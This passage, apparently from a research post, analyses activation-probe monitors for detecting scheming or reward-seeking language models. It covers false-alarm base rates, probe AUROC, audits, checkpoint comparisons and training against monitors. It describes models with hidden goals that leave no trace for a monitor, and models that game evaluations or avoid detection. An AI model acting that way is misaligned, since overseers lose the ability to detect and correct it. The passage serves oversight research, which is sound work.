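The last point matters especially for a monitor that reads activations. If the model rarely considers its hidden goal, its activations in most episodes may contain no trace of the goal for even a perfect monitor to find. They would contain a reward belief and a habit of acting on it, as an ordinary reward-seeker's would.

The researcher does not believe that this checkpoint was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, mainly because it was not capable enough. But the researcher worries that developers will take loose evidence of reward-seeking as proof that a more capable model is not seeking reward for some further purpose.

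### How many alarms would be real

Even a monitor that did detect scheming would face the problem of rare events. Suppose that 1 episode in 1,000 involves scheming, and that the monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 episodes there are 100 cases of scheming, of which it catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 innocent episodes. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90+999}\approx 8\%.$$

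Nobody knows how common scheming is, so the rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. With the same rate and the same 90% detection, the false-alarm rate largely determines how useful an alarm is:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 episodes | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 90% |

Current probes fall far short of the performance in the first row. If the scores in both groups followed normal curves of equal width, catching 90% of cases with 1% false alarms would require an AUROC of about 0.995. At Montoya and colleagues' 0.81, a threshold with 1% false alarms would catch only about 14% of cases, and about 1.4% of alarms would be real. Their probe was for evaluation awareness, so even these figures assume that a scheming detector would perform as well.

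A monitor that responded only to the reward belief would do even worse, because it would be equally likely to flag each of the three agents in the example. If it flagged 90% of all 100,000 episodes, 90 of the 90,000 flagged episodes would involve scheming. That is 0.1%, the same share as in the unflagged episodes.

Adding a second test helps if its mistakes are independent. After an alarm from a monitor with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, a second alarm from an equally good, independent test would raise the probability of scheming from 8% to 89%. Two probes trained on similar prompts might make the same mistakes, and the second would then add much less. A behavioural test that changes the model's beliefs about later influence would be more likely than a second probe to fail for different reasons.

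### Audits, checkpoints and held-out probes

Defenders of the monitor can reply that investigators could use it in an audit to choose which episodes to examine, without treating a single flag as proof of scheming. In the example above, checking the 1,089 flagged episodes is much less work than checking all 100,000, and it would uncover 90 of the 100 real cases. The reading also does not have to identify a motive if investigators only want to know which environments lead a model to infer an unintended reward.

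An audit can also pool many episodes. If the monitor flags 1% of innocent episodes, a model that never schemes should trigger about 100 alarms in 10,000 episodes. A model that schemes in 1% of episodes should trigger about 189, a difference too large to be chance. But one that schemes in 0.1% of episodes should trigger about 109, and that difference could easily be chance. Pooling does not help when the reading is equally likely under every motive. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, so investigators would have to repeat the audit for each kind they care about.

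Using the monitor this way requires knowing its false-alarm rate, which is a reason to compare checkpoints of the same model. A bias that affects every checkpoint equally cancels out, as in Højmark and colleagues' work on o3.

The probe must also measure the same thing at each checkpoint. Heidari and colleagues tested this for evaluation awareness in Olmo 3, a family of models whose intermediate versions are public. The directions they found after each of the three later stages of training were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. Their similarity to the pretrained model's direction was only 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. Someone who reused a probe from the pretrained model could therefore mistake a rotation of the representation for a change in awareness.

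The same comparison shows how a stable reading can hide a change in behaviour. The probe's accuracy levelled off after the first stage of fine-tuning, but steering along its direction had a growing effect through the later stages, which means the models' output became more sensitive to the information the probe reads. Sensitivity to reward beliefs distinguishes an intent-aligned agent from one that follows the grader, so developers would have to repeat both the reading and the steering intervention at every checkpoint.

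Comparing checkpoints from before and after safety training would be particularly useful. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in certain settings without changing its preferences. If a model became more honest while the reading of its beliefs changed from "the grader rewards completion" to "the grader rewards honesty", developers could change the belief back and see whether the honesty disappeared. If it did, the training had probably taught the model about its grader. This would not show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake.

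Training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative, so developers who plan to rely on a belief probe have good reason to keep its output out of the reward and reserve it for audits. Redwood Research argues that this precaution is necessary but not sufficient, because other changes to training could also make a model better at gaming evaluations or more inclined to avoid detection. If a reading improves after such a change, developers would need to find out why before treating the model as safer.
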